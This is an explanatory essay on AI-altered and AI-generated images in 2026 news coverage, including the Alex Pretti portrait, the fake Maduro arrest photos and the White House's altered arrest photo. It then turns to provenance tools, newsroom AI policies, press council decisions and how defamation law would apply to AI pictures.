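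The podcaster Joe Rogan told his audience on the Wednesday that the channel had made Pretti look handsome in the picture to win him more sympathy. Rogan was wrong about who had altered it. A spokesperson told Snopes that MS NOW had used the picture without knowing it had been altered. The Daily Mail and the International Business Times ran the same version, which supports the channel's account. But Rogan's suspicion was easy to believe, because the change happened to suit a programme that was sharply critical of the shooting.

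MS NOW re-edited the segment on YouTube, replaced its thumbnail, and added an editor's note. The note, reproduced in TheWrap's *Joe Rogan Mocks AI-Altered Alex Pretti Image Accidentally Aired by MS NOW*, disclosed that the earlier thumbnail had been "an AI-enhanced image of Alex Pretti". It didn't mention where the picture had come from, what was wrong with it, or that the channel had also used it on television and on its website, as Snopes found. Someone who read only the word "enhanced" might have thought the earlier thumbnail was more accurate than its replacement.

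### Why enhancement invents detail

Brightening a photograph applies the same arithmetic to every pixel, so it changes how the picture looks without adding anything to the scene. Older methods of enlarging also add nothing to the scene, because they fill the new pixels with averages of their neighbours. The picture gets bigger but stays just as blurred.

Generative sharpening adds guessed detail, as it did to the surveillance picture of the FBI's suspect. If each pixel in a low-resolution copy stands for a block of 16 pixels in a sharp one, the copy records only the rough average of each block. An enormous number of different blocks share that average, and one might contain an eyelash, another a wrinkle and another plain skin. The software generates one that fits well with the sharp pictures it was trained on.

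General-purpose tools alter photographs more extensively. PetaPixel explains that a model such as ChatGPT or Google's Nano Banana uses the photograph and the user's request together as a prompt to create a new image, so it can change parts of the picture that were already clear. The width of Pretti's shoulders was already clear, for example, but the software redrew them along with everything else. PetaPixel adds that these models tend to make people better looking, which would explain the flattering portrait even if nobody meant to flatter him.

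Journalists have also published AI-altered versions of their own photographs. On the night of the November 2026 midterm elections, Olivia Reingold, a reporter for The Free Press, posted a photograph of a woman's shoes and handbag from the victory party of Abdul El-Sayed, Michigan's Democratic senator-elect. Her caption listed the designer brands she had seen there. Vanity Fair noticed details on the bag and shoes that the real products do not have. Reingold then said she had used ChatGPT "to brighten and sharpen" the photograph, and that the woman was real and had been wearing those brands, so "the observation holds".

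The claim may well be true, since Reingold was in the room and could see the bag, but the picture no longer supports it. People recognise a brand by small details such as a clasp or the stitching, and these are what the software is most likely to make up. The A.V. Club's *Free Press journalist unashamedly admits she "sharpened" anti-El-Sayed photo with ChatGPT* points out that many digital ways to edit a photograph add no new information to it. Reingold could have used any of them to brighten hers.

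### Altered frames of the shooting

Other people enhanced stills from the videos of Pretti's death. These images were unrelated to MS NOW's portrait, though news reports often mentioned the two together.

The best-known AI-altered image of Alex Pretti came from a very blurry frame. It seemed to show officers surrounding him while one pointed a gun at his head, according to an AFP report in SpaceDaily's *'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate* (2026). Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, displayed it during a Senate floor speech that week. His office later expressed regret and said staff had not realised it had been edited, according to Particle.news' *AI-Manipulated Alex Pretti Image Reaches Senate as MS NOW Edits Coverage*, an automated digest of press reports.

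Anyone looking for errors in the image could have found them. Thompson (2026), in *AI-Altered Image Of Immigration Officers' Scuffle With Alex Pretti*, noted that one agent had no head or hands, and explained that the software had added sharp errors where the original was blurry. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) also found that a leg had blended into a gun on the ground. Durbin's speech did not depend on these details, and his staff could have shown a blurred frame from one of the real videos of the shooting, which would have been less striking but accurate.

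A second altered frame was more damaging because it changed the fact in dispute. It showed Pretti with what looked like a handgun in his right hand, and a retired general, Raymond Thomas, shared it on X in response to statements by senior members of the administration. PolitiFact reported that the videos show Pretti holding his phone before agents tackled him and removed his weapon. It traced the altered image to Google's Gemini and thought it might have begun with a request to enhance the footage. If so, the software had to turn a small, dark, blurred shape that could have been a phone or a pistol into a definite object, and it rendered the phone as a gun.

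### The handcuffed Maduro

All of these pictures were based on real photographs or video. Three weeks before the Pretti shooting, German newsrooms received an entirely fabricated photograph from picture suppliers.

US forces captured Maduro in Caracas on 3 January 2026. President Trump announced it within hours, but at first the government released no pictures of Maduro in custody, according to EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*. Fabricated pictures appeared in their place the same day. *AI Images of Nicolás Maduro's Arrest Circulate on Numerous Media Outlets* (Lakić, 2026) reports that news sites in Bosnia and neighbouring countries published some of them.

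One AI-generated picture showed Nicolás Maduro in handcuffs and a bloodied shirt, surrounded by soldiers. The Berliner Morgenpost, a daily owned by the Funke media group, published it with the credit "ddp/WD/Polaris". The German photo agency ddp had received the picture from a partner agency, Polaris, with no notice that it was AI-made, and had supplied it to the paper. AFP, a news agency and fact-checker, alerted the editors. They deleted the picture, published a correction, apologised to readers and explained how the mistake had happened, according to the reports collected in Ground News' *Viral Image of Nicolás Maduro Being Led Away From Plane Isn't Real* (2026). ddp and another agency, laif, withdrew the file and repeated that they do not allow AI-made material for journalistic use.

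Particle.news' *Photo Agencies Retract AI-Generated Image of Maduro After Forensic Review* lists AFP's evidence. One soldier's hand lacked a little finger. Blood had soaked Maduro's shirt, but the undershirt beneath it stayed largely clean. The scar on his forehead was much larger than in verified photographs. The verification toolkit InVID-WeVerify put the likelihood of AI generation at 84%, and Google's Backstory, a tool for investigating an image's origin, found strong evidence of synthetic manipulation.

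Each item is weaker alone than the list suggests. A soldier may have lost a finger, or the angle may hide it, and 84% leaves a real chance of error. Particle.news' *Fact-Checkers Expose AI Fakes of Maduro Capture* also reported that detection tools gave inconsistent results on the Maduro fakes. The clean undershirt is better evidence, because blood would normally spread from one layer to the next, and the comparison with real pictures is better still. Myth Detector's *Another Fabricated Photo of Nicolás Maduro's Arrest Circulates* examined an image that fits the same description, with a red stain on a white shirt, and found that Maduro wears no white shirt in any authentic picture from his capture. It also found that the soldiers' hands merged and that one side of the moustache was longer than the other.

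An editor under pressure might miss a lopsided moustache, but the more basic question was who had stood beside a special forces unit with a camera, and how the picture had reached a commercial agency before the White House released its own. The credit line listed only two agencies that had passed the file along and the letters WD, which may stand for whoever gave it to Polaris but would have meant nothing to a reader. By 9 January Polaris had still not explained where the picture came from.

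### What picture agencies check

Newspapers seldom ask that question about an agency picture, because answering it is part of what they pay the agency for. German law also generally lets them rely on agency material, under a principle known as the agency privilege. A later section covers its limits, along with the law on careless publication. Newsrooms have another reason to trust their suppliers, which is the number of pictures they receive. DW has received an average of 140,000 agency images a day since the start of 2026, according to *How fake images from Iran misled media outlets* (Baig and Kietzmann, 2026).

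Agencies also rely on one another, so one supplier's failure can reach many newsrooms. In March 2026 the Dutch news agency ANP removed about 1,000 pictures of Iran after suspecting that AI had manipulated some of them. The Iranian agency SalamPix had sold them to the French agency Abaca Press, which passed them to ANP, dpa Picture Alliance, Imago and ddp. Der Spiegel published one, the Dutch broadcaster RTL published three, and DW found that it had also used some. Baig and Kietzmann describe a picture of a supposed gunman at a Tehran protest with mismatched shoes and part of one hand missing. Flawed SalamPix pictures went back to November 2022, so the agencies had been selling the firm's work for more than three years before anyone reported a problem.

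The agencies then blocked SalamPix, as The Decoder reported, and many sent out kill notices, which instruct clients to take a picture down. Fakes can still come back, because a kill notice works only if clients see it and act on it, and it doesn't reach copies on social media. In March 2026, several large Taiwanese outlets ran an AI image of Maduro in a solitary cell, with a story that he shouted at night that he was still president. Fact-checkers had exposed the image in January, according to Annie Lab's *Taiwan media share outdated AI-generated 'Maduro in detention' image as real* (2026).

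That June, the trade association of Germany's picture agencies said that its members put considerable staff and technology into checking where pictures come from, but that nobody can fully guarantee that every image is authentic (BVPA, 2026). It said this applies equally to publishers, platforms and technology companies. This is fair as a statement about detection, since the visible flaws in AI images are disappearing as the software improves. It is a weaker excuse for the Maduro picture, because ddp could have asked Polaris for the photographer's name without detecting anything in the pixels. That check will still work when AI images have no visible flaws, although a dishonest supplier can make up a name, and SalamPix sent its fakes with dated captions. The news agency dpa's guidelines generally prohibit AI-generated photographs in its news service (dpa, 2026), but such a rule only helps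 if somebody recognises that a picture is AI-generated.

### A fake from the White House

Fact-checkers exposed the Maduro fakes partly by comparing them with official pictures. Myth Detector, for example, doubted the bloodied image in part because neither Trump nor any government agency had posted it, and compared it with the photograph Trump had published of Maduro aboard the USS Iwo Jima. Less than three weeks later, the White House itself published an altered photograph.

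Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, took part in a protest at a church in St Paul, Minnesota, where one of the pastors was also a senior official at Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Federal agents arrested her on 22 January 2026. That morning Kristi Noem, the Homeland Security secretary, posted a photograph of the arrest in which Levy Armstrong's expression is neutral. The White House later posted an altered version on its official X account that showed her sobbing, with tears running down her face, and called her a "far-left agitator" in the caption. EFF, a digital rights group, pointed out that the alteration had also darkened her skin.

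The White House did not deny altering the photo of Levy Armstrong. "The memes will continue," an official replied, according to NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist*. The account had posted many AI pictures before, but most were too cartoonish to be mistaken for news. This one was realistic, carried no watermark or notice, and accompanied an announcement of a real arrest. In an Associated Press report published by Fortune, misinformation experts described that difference as the new danger. Levy Armstrong's lawyer, Jordan Kushner, who was present at the arrest, told The Intercept (2026) that she had been "calm, rational, and dignified". She released her own video of the arrest the next day, Fortune (2026) reported.

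News organisations handled the picture well, publishing it as evidence of what the White House had done. Most mentioned the alteration in the headline. CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest* described both versions and named who had posted each. The Guardian built a slider that let readers drag from one face to the other. The New York Times ran both versions through the detection service Resemble.AI, which judged Noem's to be real and found signs of manipulation in the other. The Times then used AI tools to make near-identical fakes, showing how easily such an image could be produced.

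Reporters also had an unusual advantage, because Noem, a member of the same government, had already published the original. If she had not, their only evidence against a photograph from the official account of the president's office would have been a lawyer's denial and an estimate from a detection tool. Many outlets would probably have run the photograph with the credit "White House", as they routinely do with official pictures of closed meetings and military operations. When only officials can photograph an event, there may be no second picture to compare.

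### What provenance data could have caught

Provenance data is attached to a file and records where the file came from and how it was edited. The simplest form is a caption and credit, which anyone can type. A stronger form, Content Credentials, follows C2PA, a technical standard that camera makers and software companies developed together. The camera or editing program records what it did, adds a digital fingerprint of the image, and signs both with a cryptographic key. If somebody later changes the image without updating the record, the fingerprint no longer matches.

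A news agency that required a signed record from the camera would have rejected the fake Maduro picture. It would also have rejected most genuine news photographs, since few arrive with such a record, so editors cannot treat a missing one as a sign of forgery. In the Purcell case, an editing history could have shown afterwards which tool Nine's graphics staff used on the dress, the point on which Nine and Adobe disagreed.

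Metadata would probably have done little to help in Pretti's case. His real portrait was a copy of a print, so it had no camera record. The altered version may at first have carried a record of the AI tool, but screenshots and many social media platforms strip out such data, and MS NOW took the picture from the internet. Comparing the picture with the union's copy was a better check, and viewers did so within hours.

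A hidden watermark is harder to remove because it is part of the picture. Google embeds one, called SynthID, in the pixels of images made with its AI tools, and its software can check for it later. SynthID helped expose another fake image of Maduro, which showed soldiers leading him away from a plane. An X user named Weber made the image with Gemini about 20 minutes after Trump's announcement and cropped out the visible watermark before posting it, but Full Fact found the hidden one in some versions. The method works only on images from companies that use such marks, and even then it is not fully reliable. When The Intercept tested the White House picture of Levy Armstrong, Google's system first identified it as manipulated with Google's AI tools, but later tests gave different results.

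Signed credentials would not have settled that case either, unless whoever altered the picture had left the editing record in place. The White House could have signed the finished file with its own key, and the valid signature would have shown only that the picture came from the White House.

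## What newsroom rules and press councils allow

The picture agency ddp already prohibited AI-made material for journalistic use when it sent the fake Maduro photograph to the Berliner Morgenpost. Many newsrooms now have similar rules. Several countries also have press councils, in which publishers and journalists judge complaints about the press. The AI clauses in these rules mostly cover how a picture was made. Older rules on privacy and fairness, which also apply to photographs and drawings, usually protect the person shown.

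### From outright bans to captions

The Associated Press (AP) supplies pictures to news organisations around the world, so its rules affect what many others publish. Barrett's *Standards around generative AI* (2023) applies AP's existing ban on altering any element of its photographs, video or sound to generative AI, so staff may not use the technology to add or remove anything. AP also will not send out AI images that it knows or suspects to be "false depictions of reality", unless an AI illustration or artwork is itself the subject of a news story and the caption clearly labels it.

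AP revised its AI guidelines in 2026. The uses listed in MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026) all involve words, such as translation, transcription, document summaries and headlines, and a journalist must review the output. Nothing on that list relaxes the ban on altering photographs. AP has probably kept the ban, because customers buy its pictures as records of events.

Two other newsrooms have simpler rules. The Narwhal, a Canadian environmental news site, does not use AI to write articles or create photos, videos or illustrations. The Asahi Shimbun, one of Japan's largest newspapers, adopted its guidelines on 1 November 2026. They divide AI use into supporting, organising and generating, according to Media Innovation's *朝日新聞、取材・報道でのAI利用指針を策定 生成関与時は読者に説明* (2026), and the paper must explain to readers when generation played a large part. It does not use images or video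 that its reporters have made with AI, even with an explanation.

BBC staff must not use generative AI for news stories or factual research, and an internal steering group oversees other uses, according to *Corporation AI leads lift the lid on soon-to-be-published guidance* in the trade magazine Broadcast. Two of the BBC's AI executives, Rachel Jupp and Peter Archer, described the guidance to the magazine before it was published. The BBC's current editorial guidelines, which took effect on 1 September 2025, put more emphasis on how programme-makers should use AI, according to Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*. An AI re-creation in a documentary about a trial would be a hard case for a rule based on purpose, since a documentary is factual but is not a news story.

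The New York Times' rules depend on who is doing the work. Contributing photographers may adjust a picture's colour only minimally, and only to show the event as it happened, according to Brinsa's *Your AI Policy Ends Where the Auto Setting Begins* (2026). Freelance writers may not use AI to draft, edit or rephrase their copy, while staff have separate guidelines and approved tools, according to Arab News' *NYT warns freelancers over AI use following string of accidents* (2026).

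The Guardian amended its editorial code in March 2026 to set rules for generative AI. According to Creative Brands' *The Guardian Updates Editorial Code to Define Clear Rules for Generative AI* (2026), the main requirements are human oversight, openness with readers, and a senior editor's approval for any significant use.

In practice, The Baltimore Sun is the most permissive of these newsrooms because it publishes captioned AI cartoons of local politicians. Its publisher has not explained what he would refuse to print.

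| Newsroom | Rule or practice that bears on AI pictures | What editors still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| AP (2023 text) | No AI changes to photos, video or sound; no AI images that falsely depict reality; a labelled AI illustration only if it is the subject of the story | Whether a picture is authentic |
| BBC | No generative AI for news stories or factual research | Where news and factual research end |
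| New York Times | Photo contributors may make only minimal colour changes | Which AI tools staff may use |
| The Guardian | Significant AI use needs a senior editor's approval and openness with readers | Whether a particular use is justified |
| Asahi Shimbun | No AI images or video made by its reporters | When to explain other AI use to readers |
| The Narwhal | No AI photos, videos or illustrations | Nothing, for pictures it makes itself |
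| Baltimore Sun (practice) | AI cartoons with a caption | Whom to show, and how |

Newsrooms have reason to be stricter about pictures than about text. Poynter (2025), a journalism institute in Florida that publishes model guidelines for newsrooms, treats visuals as the use of AI that most endangers audience trust. Some outlets also distinguish among visuals. The news site Axios lets staff use AI to help with some data visualisations, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026). An editor can check a chart against its figures but has nothing to check an invented facial expression against.

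AP's 2023 text does not mention courts or politicians. It has no separate rule for pictures of real people and, because its ban is complete, does not need one. Editors working under the other rules have to decide how those rules apply to a picture of a particular person.

### An AI sketch of a defendant

Suppose a judge has banned cameras from a murder trial and a newspaper has no artist there. A reporter who attended describes the defendant to an image generator, supplies a police photograph for the face, and asks for a pastel sketch.

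The Narwhal and the Asahi Shimbun would have to refuse an AI-generated picture of a real person, whatever the caption said. The BBC presumably would too, since a picture that illustrates a news story is part of the story.

AP's rules need more interpretation because its ban on alterations covers photographs and recordings, and the sketch is neither. Its rule on false depictions of reality is the relevant one. The picture has some basis, since the reporter did see the defendant, but the software chose the set of his mouth, the position of his hands and where he was looking. A news agency could hardly send that out as a picture of the hearing. It could send out the fake sketch of Sam Bankman-Fried, with a clear caption, to illustrate a story about the fake.

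The Times's rules, as reported, do not quite cover the sketch, because the limit on colour changes applies to photographs and the ban on AI drafting applies to freelance writing. Still, a paper that restricts colour changes so closely is unlikely to accept an invented face. At the Guardian, a senior editor could in principle approve the sketch and tell readers how it was made. The editor would then have to consider that pastel strokes suggest an artist sat in the courtroom, a point the rule does not spell out.

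In Germany, the press code would also apply. The German Press Council requires editors to label AI images as symbolic pictures, the term for generic illustrations such as a photo of handcuffs beside a crime story. The label is much less suitable for an image of a named man on a particular day of his trial. A reader could understand from the label that the drawing was not an exact record and still believe that the defendant had slumped in his chair.

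The label would also not stop readers from identifying the person shown. In December 2023 the council reprimanded the tabloid site Bild.de over its report on the trial of a pharmacist who had sold a contaminated glucose product to a pregnant woman. The woman and her unborn child died. Bild.de published personal details about the pharmacist, the name of her pharmacy, and a photograph of her with only a bar across her eyes. The council found that this made her identifiable and breached the code, even though the court had convicted her. In another case it objected to recognisable photographs of a murder suspect because the police had already caught him, so the public no longer needed to know his face. It also found that the word "killer" in the headline had prejudged him.

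By that reasoning, a recognisable AI sketch would harm the defendant's privacy about as much as a photograph, with or without a notice. Defendants who hide their faces behind folders on their way into German courts would gain little if a newspaper could generate the face from an old picture. The objection to "killer" could also apply to the drawing. If the software gave an unconvicted man a cruel mouth, a council could reasonably ask whether the paper had prejudged him, and the editors could not defend the image by saying he had looked that way.

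### An AI caricature of a minister

Suppose the same paper's opinion page wants to mock a minister who has broken a promise on taxes, and an editor asks an image generator for a caricature of the minister with a very long nose. Few readers would take the image for a record of a real event.

The complete bans still apply. The Narwhal's ban explicitly includes illustrations. The Asahi Shimbun's rule concerns pictures that its reporters make, so it is less clear whether it would cover an outside artist who used AI, such as David Szauder, whom The New Yorker hired for its portrait of Sam Altman.

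AP's rule is better read as allowing it to distribute the caricature only if the caricature became news, for example because the minister's opponents had posted it. Read literally, the rule does not forbid the caricature, because a nose half a metre long is not a false depiction of reality in the way a fake photograph is. But AP would not need an exception for AI artwork that is itself in the news if it could use AI artwork whenever it liked. Under the 2023 rules, AP staff also could not make the caricature with ChatGPT, which they could try out but not use for publishable content.

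Under the Guardian's approach, a senior editor might approve the caricature and reject the sketch. Baltimore's practice would allow the caricature with a caption, and the German council would allow it with a label. The council's spokesman, Manfred Protze, said labels are needed to avoid the impression that artificial images depict reality. A caricature doesn't give that impression, but the council's requirement covers AI images in general, with no exception for obvious ones.

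The minister would keep some protection under the German code. At the same December 2023 meetings, the council reprimanded Welt.de for knowingly leaving up readers' insulting comments about the looks and body of the politician Carola Rackete. A newspaper caricature is likely to get more latitude than an insult in a comment thread, because it is a recognised form of political criticism. Still, an editor who accepted a picture that ridiculed only the minister's body would have a weaker defence than one who accepted a picture about the tax promise.

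Strict bans therefore treat a picture that could mislead readers about a trial the same as one that nobody would believe. The practical case for them is that nobody has to judge on deadline whether a drawing is exaggerated enough, and the paper keeps paying illustrators. A newspaper loses little by not generating caricatures, since it can commission them from a cartoonist. It loses more with courtroom sketches, because a paper with no artist in court may have no picture at all, although it can still describe the defendant in words.

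### What press councils have decided

The first German reprimand over AI pictures went to the women's magazine Lisa, which had published a supplement of 99 pasta recipes. Software had produced both the recipes and the photographs of the dishes. Deutscher Presserat's *Mit KI generierte Bilder müssen gekennzeichnet werden* (2023) reports that the pictures should have carried a notice under guideline 2.2 of the press code, which requires editors to mark symbolic illustrations. The council decided that the magazine had misled its readers by omitting the notice. It found no breach in the recipes, because the code has no labelling requirement for text. That distinction fits the wording of the code, but it serves readers less well, since anyone who cooked from the supplement relied more on the recipes than on the pictures.

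The council has three grades of sanction, and Lisa received the most serious, a public reprimand. The 111 complaints the council dealt with that week led to 14 reprimands, 18 formal disapprovals and 26 advisory notices. The council decided the Lisa case under its existing rule on symbolic pictures and did not need a new one on AI.

In September 2024 the council added a passage to the code's preamble stating that anyone who commits to the code is responsible for all editorial content, however it was produced, including artificially generated content. Protze explained in Deutscher Presserat's *Redaktionen auch für KI-generierte Inhalte ethisch verantwortlich* (2024) that it makes no difference to a complaint who made an item or with what tools. Under that rule, the Baltimore Sun would be responsible for its cartoons no matter who wrote the prompt.

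The Austrian Press Council reached a similar result about a human contributor. In 2025 the newspaper Kurier published an interview with Clint Eastwood that its freelance author had assembled from his earlier remarks. None of the quotations was invented. According to the council's *Tätigkeitsbericht des Österreichischen Presserats für das Jahr 2025*, the breach lay in presenting old remarks as a new conversation without telling readers. The publisher's lawyer argued that the paper was not to blame because it could not have expected such a mistake from an experienced journalist. The council disagreed, reasoning that publishers could otherwise always shift the fault to the freelancer.

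Both parts of that decision are relevant to AI depictions. A publisher that blames its software or the agency that supplied a picture makes much the same argument as Kurier's lawyer. And if real quotations can mislead when an editor arranges them as an interview, invented answers from an avatar of a dead person are open to a stronger objection. But Jim Acosta told his audience that Joaquin Oliver's avatar was AI, while the Austrian council criticised Kurier for making no comparable disclosure.

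Another Austrian case involved harm that labeling an image cannot fix. In April 2025 the news site vol.at reported on a young woman found severely injured by a road in Dubai, probably the victim of a crime. The article's main picture overlaid the city's skyline with teeth, in reference to her injuries, and a phone showing an unblurred photograph of her in revealing clothes. After a reader complained, the council found a serious violation of her dignity and privacy and said that the montage mocked her suffering. It recommended that the site speak to the graphic designer, and noted that the teeth had since been removed from the picture.

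The decision does not mention AI, and the result would have been the same whatever software the designer had used, because the site wronged the woman by how it chose to portray her. Readers would have learned nothing from a notice that the picture was artificial, since none of them would have believed there were giant teeth over Dubai.

The Austrian council handled 503 cases in 2025, and its annual report summarises a selection. None of the summarised cases concerns an AI picture, and the Lisa decision did not involve a real person's likeness. An editor predicting how either council would judge an AI sketch of a defendant therefore has to reason from decisions like those on the pharmacist and the montage.

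Councils also consider what editors do after a mistake. When the Austrian daily Der Standard published an unblurred photograph of pupils on their way to a memorial after the 2025 school shooting in Graz, it removed the picture at once and helped one girl's mother stop photo agencies from spreading it further. The council found no breach, partly for that reason. Kurier also acted promptly, publicly admitting its error and ending its work with the author, but was still found in breach. A paper that printed a fake photograph by mistake might therefore be treated leniently if it corrected the error as fully as the Berliner Morgenpost did.

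Not every publisher accepts a council's authority. The publisher of krone.at, an Austrian news site that appears in several of the 2025 cases, has never recognised the council's arbitration. In Britain, most national and regional newspapers belong to the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO). IPSO's *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?* invites complaints about articles suspected of containing AI-generated content or sources, under the same Editors' Code that applies to everything else. The Guardian's *Editorial Code of Practice Guidelines* (2026) builds on the Editors' Code, but the paper is not an IPSO member, so IPSO cannot rule on its AI pictures.

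The United States has no national press council. The closest equivalent to a shared code is that of the Society of Professional Journalists, which is voluntary and unenforceable. The society is now revising it for the first time in 12 years, mainly because of AI, according to *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code* (Noveck, 2026). Its ethics committee met in Indianapolis in June and produced a draft of 967 words, 73 more than the current code. The society also wants the code to guide independent "creator journalists". Acosta now works much like one, without a large newsroom's rules to follow.

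### Why newsrooms break their own rules

Some breaches happen because software does more than its user realises. In November 2026 the New York Times told contributing photographers not to use Photoshop 2027, from release 28.0.0 onward, on its assignments for the time being. Meaghan Looram, the director of photography, and Josh Haner, one of her deputies, warned that some functions may use generative AI without making this clear. A photographer could have changed what a picture showed while believing she was making a permitted adjustment.

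The Times's solution is easy to follow because anyone can check a version number. But it can't last, since photographers will eventually need newer software, and a rule about one program doesn't help with another that behaves the same way. The warning is also relevant to the dispute between Nine and Adobe over Georgie Purcell's dress. It shows that professional picture editors now take seriously the possibility that a tool could generate material unnoticed, but it doesn't show that this happened at Nine in 2024, when the software was different.

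Rules also tend to be strictest for the people with the least power in a newsroom. In May 2026 the Times reminded freelancers that they must not use AI to "create, draft, guide, clean up, edit, improve, or rephrase" their writing. Earlier that month, the paper had corrected an article containing a quotation that AI had fabricated. The freelancer rule would not have prevented that error, because the article was by the paper's Canada bureau chief, a staff member covered by separate guidelines.

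Many policies are also too general to stop anyone at the moment of publication. CNTI's *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism* (2026), a research review by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, found that few policies turn principles into concrete steps or provide for oversight. Policies change faster than researchers can study them, according to the review, so some newsrooms may have improved theirs since. The finding still fits the cases. For example, a policy calling only for "human oversight" would not have required a producer at MS NOW to compare Alex Pretti's portrait with the copy his union had released.

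Some newsrooms are trying to make their rules more practical. The Guardian now requires all staff to take AI training and is building its own tools to match its editorial standards, according to *The Guardian updates its AI policies around training, trust and in-house tools*. Alex Mahadevan, who works on Poynter's guidelines, says newsrooms keep asking how to build AI into their publishing systems. Those systems could also enforce checks on pictures. For instance, they could block a photograph from publication until someone entered the photographer's name, which might have delayed the fake Maduro picture.

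Newsrooms that adopted AI tools to save time and money will be tempted to skip the slow checks that make them safe. Chris Roberts, the vice chairman of the society's ethics committee, told Noveck that AI saves news organisations money but "causes a lot of trouble" when they use it badly.

The largest gap in these rules concerns pictures that newsrooms receive from outside. The Narwhal's ban, the Asahi Shimbun's ban and the Guardian's approval rule all govern what staff do with AI. MS NOW and the Berliner Morgenpost were embarrassed by pictures they had not made, so nobody there would have thought to ask permission to use AI. AP's 2023 policy is more useful here because it includes steps for checking incoming material. Journalists should try to identify the original source, run a reverse image search, and look for similar reports from trusted media. If they have any doubt that material is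 authentic, they should not use it.

Even these steps can fail. A search of other media could have reassured MS NOW about the Pretti portrait, because other outlets ran the altered version too.

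## Defamation and court reporting law applied to AI pictures

A press council can reprimand a newspaper, but someone who wants damages for a false picture has to go to court. The main claim is defamation, publishing a false statement of fact about an identifiable person that harms their reputation. Judges have applied defamation law for decades to doctored photographs, invented quotations and misleading magazine covers, and those decisions are the best guide to how they would treat an AI picture.

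In an imaginary case, Martin Hale is on trial for murder in a courtroom that allows no cameras. On Tuesday a pathologist describes the victim's injuries, and Hale sits calmly throughout. A newspaper gives his police photograph to an image generator and publishes a realistic picture of him sobbing, with the caption "AI-generated image: Martin Hale in court on Tuesday".

### What readers take from the picture

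A defamation plaintiff in the United States has to prove a false and defamatory statement of fact, publication to a third party, fault and damage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies*. The plaintiff must also show that the statement is about them.

A picture can convey a fact without any words. Readers who see a realistic picture of Hale sobbing may conclude that Hale sobbed and that a camera recorded it. The label "AI-generated" corrects the belief about the camera, but readers can still believe that Hale sobbed and that the paper used software only because it had no photograph. The Arizona judges in *State v. Horcasitas* found a similar gap in the notice on the Pelkey video.

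The caption names Hale, so identification is easy to establish. It is harder when the person pictured is invented. Peter Odom had asked what would happen if Law&Crime's made-up jurors looked like real people. Under English law, a claimant generally doesn't have to prove that the publisher meant to refer to them. But in *O'Shea v MGN* (2001), the High Court rejected a claim by a woman who resembled the model in a newspaper advertisement for a pornographic website, partly because publishers cannot check every photograph for lookalikes. A real person who resembled a made-up juror would probably lose for the same reason.

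### Altered quotations and altered faces

The nearest precedent on falsity is *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991), a U.S. Supreme Court case about quotations. The journalist Janet Malcolm interviewed Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst who had lost his job at the Sigmund Freud Archives, for a profile. She put words in quotation marks that appeared nowhere in more than 40 hours of tape. One passage quoted him comparing himself to an "intellectual gigolo" whom senior analysts enjoyed in private but would not take out in public. On the tape, he had said he was too junior for them to be seen with. Malcolm said she had notes of unrecorded conversations, but Masson denied that those conversations had covered anything in the article.

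Masson argued that any change beyond grammar or syntax made a quotation false. The Court disagreed, because reporters routinely tidy up what people say. It held that a changed quotation is false only if the change materially alters the meaning, including any meaning conveyed by "the manner or fact of expression". It ruled that a jury could find such a change in five of the six disputed passages, including the one about the gigolo. A later jury found some of the quotations false and one defamatory, but decided that Malcolm had not been reckless, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*.

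By that test, the wrong tie in Hale's picture would be immaterial, like corrected grammar. The sob matters more, because readers who knew he had sat calmly through the pathologist's evidence would probably think of him differently. The paper also couldn't defend the picture by saying it hadn't changed his words, since *Masson* covers the manner of expression too.

Quotation marks mattered in *Masson* because readers take them to mean that they are getting the speaker's own words. Readers similarly expect a photorealistic picture to show a scene as it was. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the lower court's rule excusing altered quotations that rationally interpreted what Masson said, because a writer who uses quotation marks is presenting a record, not an interpretation. By analogy, Hale's newspaper could not defend a realistic picture of sobbing by arguing that anyone would have been upset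 by such evidence. It would have more freedom with a drawing, which readers expect to include some interpretation. Calling the picture an opinion would not help much. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), which the Court cited in *Masson*, it had refused to exempt everything a publisher might label opinion, because opinions often imply facts.

However, *Masson* also contains the newspaper's best argument. The Court accepted that readers might not take quotations literally if the author acknowledged that the work was a docudrama or re-created conversations from memory. An AI label is an acknowledgement of that kind, though a vague one.

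Accurate words can also mislead. Frederick Price, a television preacher, spoke as a hypothetical character in a sermon, but a broadcaster showed the clip as if he were boasting about his own wealth. LexPlug's *Price v. Stossel* summarises an appeals court's ruling that exact words are false if a new context materially changes their meaning. The court compared the clip with the sermon, not with Price's actual wealth. A witness in the Combs trial could similarly argue that Law&Crime changed the meaning of her answer by inventing a pause or glance.

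The rule can also excuse bad journalism. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) lists a quotation that the New York Times attributed to the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre but that was really an AI summary of his views. If the summary was faithful, an American court would probably not find the quotation defamatory.

Unlike Masson, who had tapes, Hale has no recording to prove his case. In the United States he would normally have to prove that he was calm, while in England the newspaper would have to prove that he sobbed. Either side would rely on people who were in the room, including the paper's reporter and any sketch artist. The transcript would be of little use, since court transcripts seldom record a defendant's expression.

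### Whether tears harm a reputation

A false picture is defamatory only if it harms the person's reputation, and crying isn't disgraceful. The California law that applied in *Masson* requires a falsehood that exposes someone to hatred, contempt or ridicule, makes others avoid him, or injures him in his work. Some readers might take Hale's tears for remorse, and so for a sign of guilt, while others would feel sorry for him.

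Hale's claim would be much stronger if the software had made him smirk while the pathologist spoke, because most people would despise a man who did that. The newspaper would have invented just as much in either picture, but defamation law protects reputation, so a person can have no remedy for an entirely false picture that does him no damage. The altered portrait of Alex Pretti, for example, flattered him.

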